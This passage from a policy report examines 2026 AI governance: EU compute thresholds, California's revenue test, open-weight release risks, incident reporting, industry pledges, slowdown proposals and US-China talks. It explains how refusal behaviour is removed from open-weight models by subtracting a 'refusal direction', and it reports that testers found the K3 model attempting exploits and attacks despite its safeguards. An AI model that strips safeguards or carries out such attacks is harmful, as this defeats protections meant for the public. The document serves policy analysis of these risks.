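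Efficiency gains also weaken the threshold over time. Moonshot says K3 improved overall scaling efficiency by about 2.5 times over K2. Suppose a certain level of ability used to require exactly 10²⁵ operations. With a 2.5-fold gain it requires

10²⁵ / 2.5 = 4 × 10²⁴

and a model with that ability now falls below the line. After a second gain of the same size, it would need only 1.6 × 10²⁴.

This example assumes that the gain applies to dangerous abilities as much as to average performance. It also assumes that the whole gain comes from architecture, but Moonshot's figure is for overall efficiency, and only part of that comes from architecture. Finally, it assumes that the developer takes the gain as a saving. Moonshot built a larger model instead, and a developer that keeps spending the same amount stays on the same side of the line.

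The last assumption is that everyone counts computation the same way. The Act's recitals include fine-tuning and synthetic data generation, but they don't mention the computation used to build a competitor's model whose answers the developer uses for distillation.

The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent experts. The Act's criteria include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results and the number of users. The Commission may also change the threshold, and the Act lists algorithmic improvements as a reason to do so. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model doesn't pose a systemic risk.

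So the law can still cover an efficient model, but not automatically. This is a real loss, because a developer can estimate computation before training starts, while benchmark results and user numbers are available only once the model exists.

### Laws that count revenue

Illinois's SB 315 includes a revenue threshold. Revenue doesn't depend on which form of attention a model uses, and accountants already measure it. But revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is, especially if the developer gives the model away.

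California's SB 53 combines the two measures. Its strictest duties apply to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and had annual revenue above $500 million. The table compares the European computation line with California's revenue line for four invented developers:

| Developer | Training computation | Annual revenue | Above 10²⁵ | Above $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
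| Large company, ordinary design | 3 × 10²⁵ | $2 billion | Yes | Yes |
| Large company, efficient design | 4 × 10²⁴ | $2 billion | No | Yes |
| Start-up with rich investors | 3 × 10²⁵ | $20 million | Yes | No |
| Small firm that retrains a downloaded model | 10²² of its own | $20 million | No | No |

A law that applied only to developers meeting both conditions would cover just the first developer, while one that applied to developers meeting either condition would cover the first three. The broader law seems better for catching dangerous models, though it would also put duties on some rich companies whose models are harmless.

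The small firm in the last row is the hardest case, because its system could be as capable as the model it downloaded. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally takes on the original developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation, which is far more than it needs to remove the model's safeguards.

### What happens to safeguards when weights are public

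A developer that runs a model on its own computers can screen requests and answers, watch for suspicious accounts, restrict risky features to approved customers and replace a faulty version overnight. These protections are part of the service around the model, so anyone who downloads the weights and runs them elsewhere must do without them or rebuild them.

The developer also can't take the weights back. The weights are files, so a copy on a private computer keeps working after the developer deletes the original. The AI Act lets the Commission order a company to withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. For an open-weight model, such an order could stop official downloads and put pressure on companies that host it, but it couldn't remove copies from private machines. Releasing K3.1 Pro likewise didn't affect the copies of K3 that people already had.

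Training a model to refuse harmful requests does change the weights, so refusals travel with them, but users can remove them. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Andy Arditi and colleagues showed this in 13 open-weight chat models. They found a direction r, with length 1, along which a model's internal vector h moves when it is about to refuse, and subtracted that part:

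h′ = h − (h · r)r

If h is (3, 4) and r is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4), which removes the refusal signal and leaves everything else the same. The models then mostly stopped refusing, with little loss of other abilities. This method may work less well on some architectures, but further training on examples of compliance should work on any of them. A new architecture is therefore unlikely to prevent people from removing refusals for long.

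A more durable approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about biological threats from the data for 6.9-billion-parameter models. The models resisted up to 300 million tokens of further training meant to restore the knowledge, but they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Filtering also seems less promising for skills that overlap with ordinary work. K3.1 Pro did well at finding software flaws even without cybersecurity data in its training, presumably because the task draws on general programming ability.

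The timing of a test therefore matters more for open-weight models. K3 became available as a service on 16 July 2026, and Moonshot planned to release its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI reported on 23 July that K3's safeguards hadn't stopped it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out attacks. That left Moonshot four days to respond before the planned release, which wasn't enough time to do much. The developer of a closed model could respond to the same finding by making its filter stricter a week later.

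Public weights have safety benefits. Nanda's team could test Anthropic's global-workspace findings on Qwen without asking Alibaba, but outsiders can't run such tests on Claude without Anthropic's cooperation. Researchers can also keep studying a model with public weights because nobody can withdraw it.

### Incident reports

Incident reporting ought to be the easiest of the four practices to share, because a report of a break-in or an escaped agent is useful whatever the model's architecture. The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. Under the accompanying Code of Practice, they have two days to file a first report of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. California allows 15 days for most critical incidents and 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

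A developer can report only what it notices. OpenAI and Anthropic keep records of how people use their services, but Moonshot has no record of what someone does with a private copy of K3. Hosting companies and victims would have to make many of the reports about open-weight models, and they may not know which model was involved, especially if someone has retrained it.

### Which developers have signed what

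The AI Act applies to any company that places a model on the European market, including Chinese and American companies. The Code of Practice is voluntary. It gives signatories an accepted way to show that they comply with the Act, and other companies have to show compliance another way. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

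The Act also exempts free and open-source models from some paperwork, but not if they pose systemic risk. K3.1 Pro might not qualify in any case, because its licence puts conditions on large commercial users, and the Commission's guidelines exclude licences with such restrictions.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry group whose members share safety research and information about threats. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. At the Seoul summit in 2024, an overlapping group of companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to state the level of risk at which they would stop development.

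The newest American arrangement is the White House accord of 29 September 2026, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press reported the agreement in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

The table shows which of the main open-weight developers are EU signatories and which are Forum members. It uses the first list of signatories, from August 2025, and the Forum's membership after the 2024 additions, so later signatories may be missing.

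| Developer | EU Code | Frontier Model Forum | Seoul commitments | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| NVIDIA | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Z.ai, MiniMax | No | No | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, Xiaomi | No | No | No | No |

The last row includes the developers of some of the strongest open-weight models. They still face rules at home. China's 2023 measures on generative AI require companies to assess and register services they offer to the public, with much of the emphasis on content. A national AI Safety Governance Framework, which a standards committee updated in 2025, covers loss of human control and the risks of open models, but is guidance rather than law. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments organised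 by an industry alliance.

These Chinese commitments resemble the Seoul ones in several ways, including promises to test models before release. The main weakness in both countries is that the company usually decides for itself whether it has kept its promise. The American accord's external auditors could improve on this if their reports become public.

### How practices differ

The *AI Safety Index*, from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, compares what companies do. For the December 2025 edition, the institute collected evidence on 35 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, governance and plans for controlling very advanced AI. It used public documents and a questionnaire. Eight independent experts then graded the companies:

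| Company | Overall grade |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| xAI | D |
| Z.ai | D |
| Meta | D |
| DeepSeek | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− |

The three companies with the best grades differ from the rest mainly in how much testing they do and publish. The grades don't divide neatly by country, since xAI and Meta got the same grade as Z.ai and DeepSeek. They don't divide neatly by whether a company releases its weights either, since xAI's main products were closed. No company scored above a D for its plans to control very advanced AI.

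The grades partly measure openness, because a company that does careful work in private gets little credit for it. Google DeepMind complained that its safety work went well beyond what the July 2025 edition captured. The experts must also combine very different kinds of evidence into one grade. The Future of Life Institute campaigns against the development of superintelligence, which could influence its choice of indicators. Independent graders reduce that risk but don't remove it, because they grade companies on the indicators the institute chooses.

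The index is more useful as a record of what companies disclose than as a measure of how safe their models are. This edition predates the break-ins and pauses of 2026 and has no grades for Moonshot, MiniMax, Xiaomi or NVIDIA.

### Proposals to slow down together

In September 2026 the head of Anthropic argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on risks can keep up. He proposed independent evaluators inside each company, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

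Amodei wrote in a second essay on 30 November that Anthropic would delay the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work, besides the dozens who had already moved. Smaller research projects continued, so the delay would set Anthropic back by somewhat less than six weeks.

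Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it won't use that model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on all developers and give the government power to halt a model that is too hard to contain, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. His other proposals include risk assessments before each training run and mandatory outside testing.

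Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, thinks the 14-day wait would stop a model from immediately improving its successor without human review. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the wait plainly inadequate. He supposes, as an optimistic case, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a dangerous level of ability. Six 14-day waits would add at most 84 days, and six of Amodei's longer waits would add 360 to 540 days. The real delay would be shorter in both cases because research would continue with the previous model.

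Häggström is right that 84 days is very little time to solve a hard research problem. The wait still has some value as a test of whether a company can follow such a rule and whether outsiders can verify it. Embedded evaluators would be important because, without them, nobody outside Anthropic can see which model its researchers are using.

OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman answered the same day with a different proposal. They want to limit how capable AI systems may become relative to people, and to raise the limits as safety methods improve. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that they also want common standards, so that companies that take longer over safety don't lose out to faster rivals.

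A limit on capability requires a measure that works across developers. According to Reece, Altman and Brockman write about sharing each model's perplexity, and seem to want Anthropic to do the same. Perplexity is available early in training and for any architecture that predicts the next token, but it depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a 100-character passage equally well, with 60 bits of uncertainty in total:

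| | Tokens | Bits per token | Perplexity | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 3 | 2³ = 8 | 0.6 |
| Model B | 30 | 2 | 2² = 4 | 0.6 |

Model B looks much better by perplexity, though the two models are equal. Developers would have to report bits per character on the same text, which none of them could have used for training. Even then, the measure wouldn't cover what a model gains from later reinforcement learning, and diffusion models would need a different calculation.

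An American law would presumably cover Meta and NVIDIA but have little power over Moonshot or DeepSeek, whose models Americans could still download. If open-weight models are about four months behind, a wait of 60 to 90 days equals half to three-quarters of that lead. Amodei also supports three bills to tighten export controls on advanced chips and related technology. Tighter controls might protect the lead that lets the US slow down without falling behind, but they would also make it harder to agree on a slowdown with China.

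Prominent Chinese experts have rejected slowing down AI development. At a forum in Hong Kong after the November essays, Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI, said development comes first, and that restrictions should apply only to systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, suggested treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and compulsory incident reports. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, a Turkish account of the forum, adds that the speakers favoured cooperation with the United States on safety. Amodei also wants companies to report serious incidents publicly, so an agreement on incident reporting looks more realistic than one on speed.

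### The US–China dialogue

The US and Chinese governments have also started with incidents. They held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The main difference is that the White House uses Donald Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Neither quoted passage defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one.

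In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described somewhat broader plans. Each side could promptly warn the other of serious incidents, and he expected them to exchange good practice on "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. This would be a modest but useful step, since the safety institutes' joint exercises have already produced methods that the two countries could discuss without revealing anything about their best models.

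Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent later said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the meeting includes this. Neither government has explained how it would check that the other was complying, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

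The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by Taiwan's UDN. Gilad Abiri argued shortly beforehand, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would fill the largest gap in these arrangements, because an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong and places no duty on any company. For an open-weight model, the most important decision comes before release, and Moonshot, DeepSeek, Meta and NVIDIA each now make it largely on their own.
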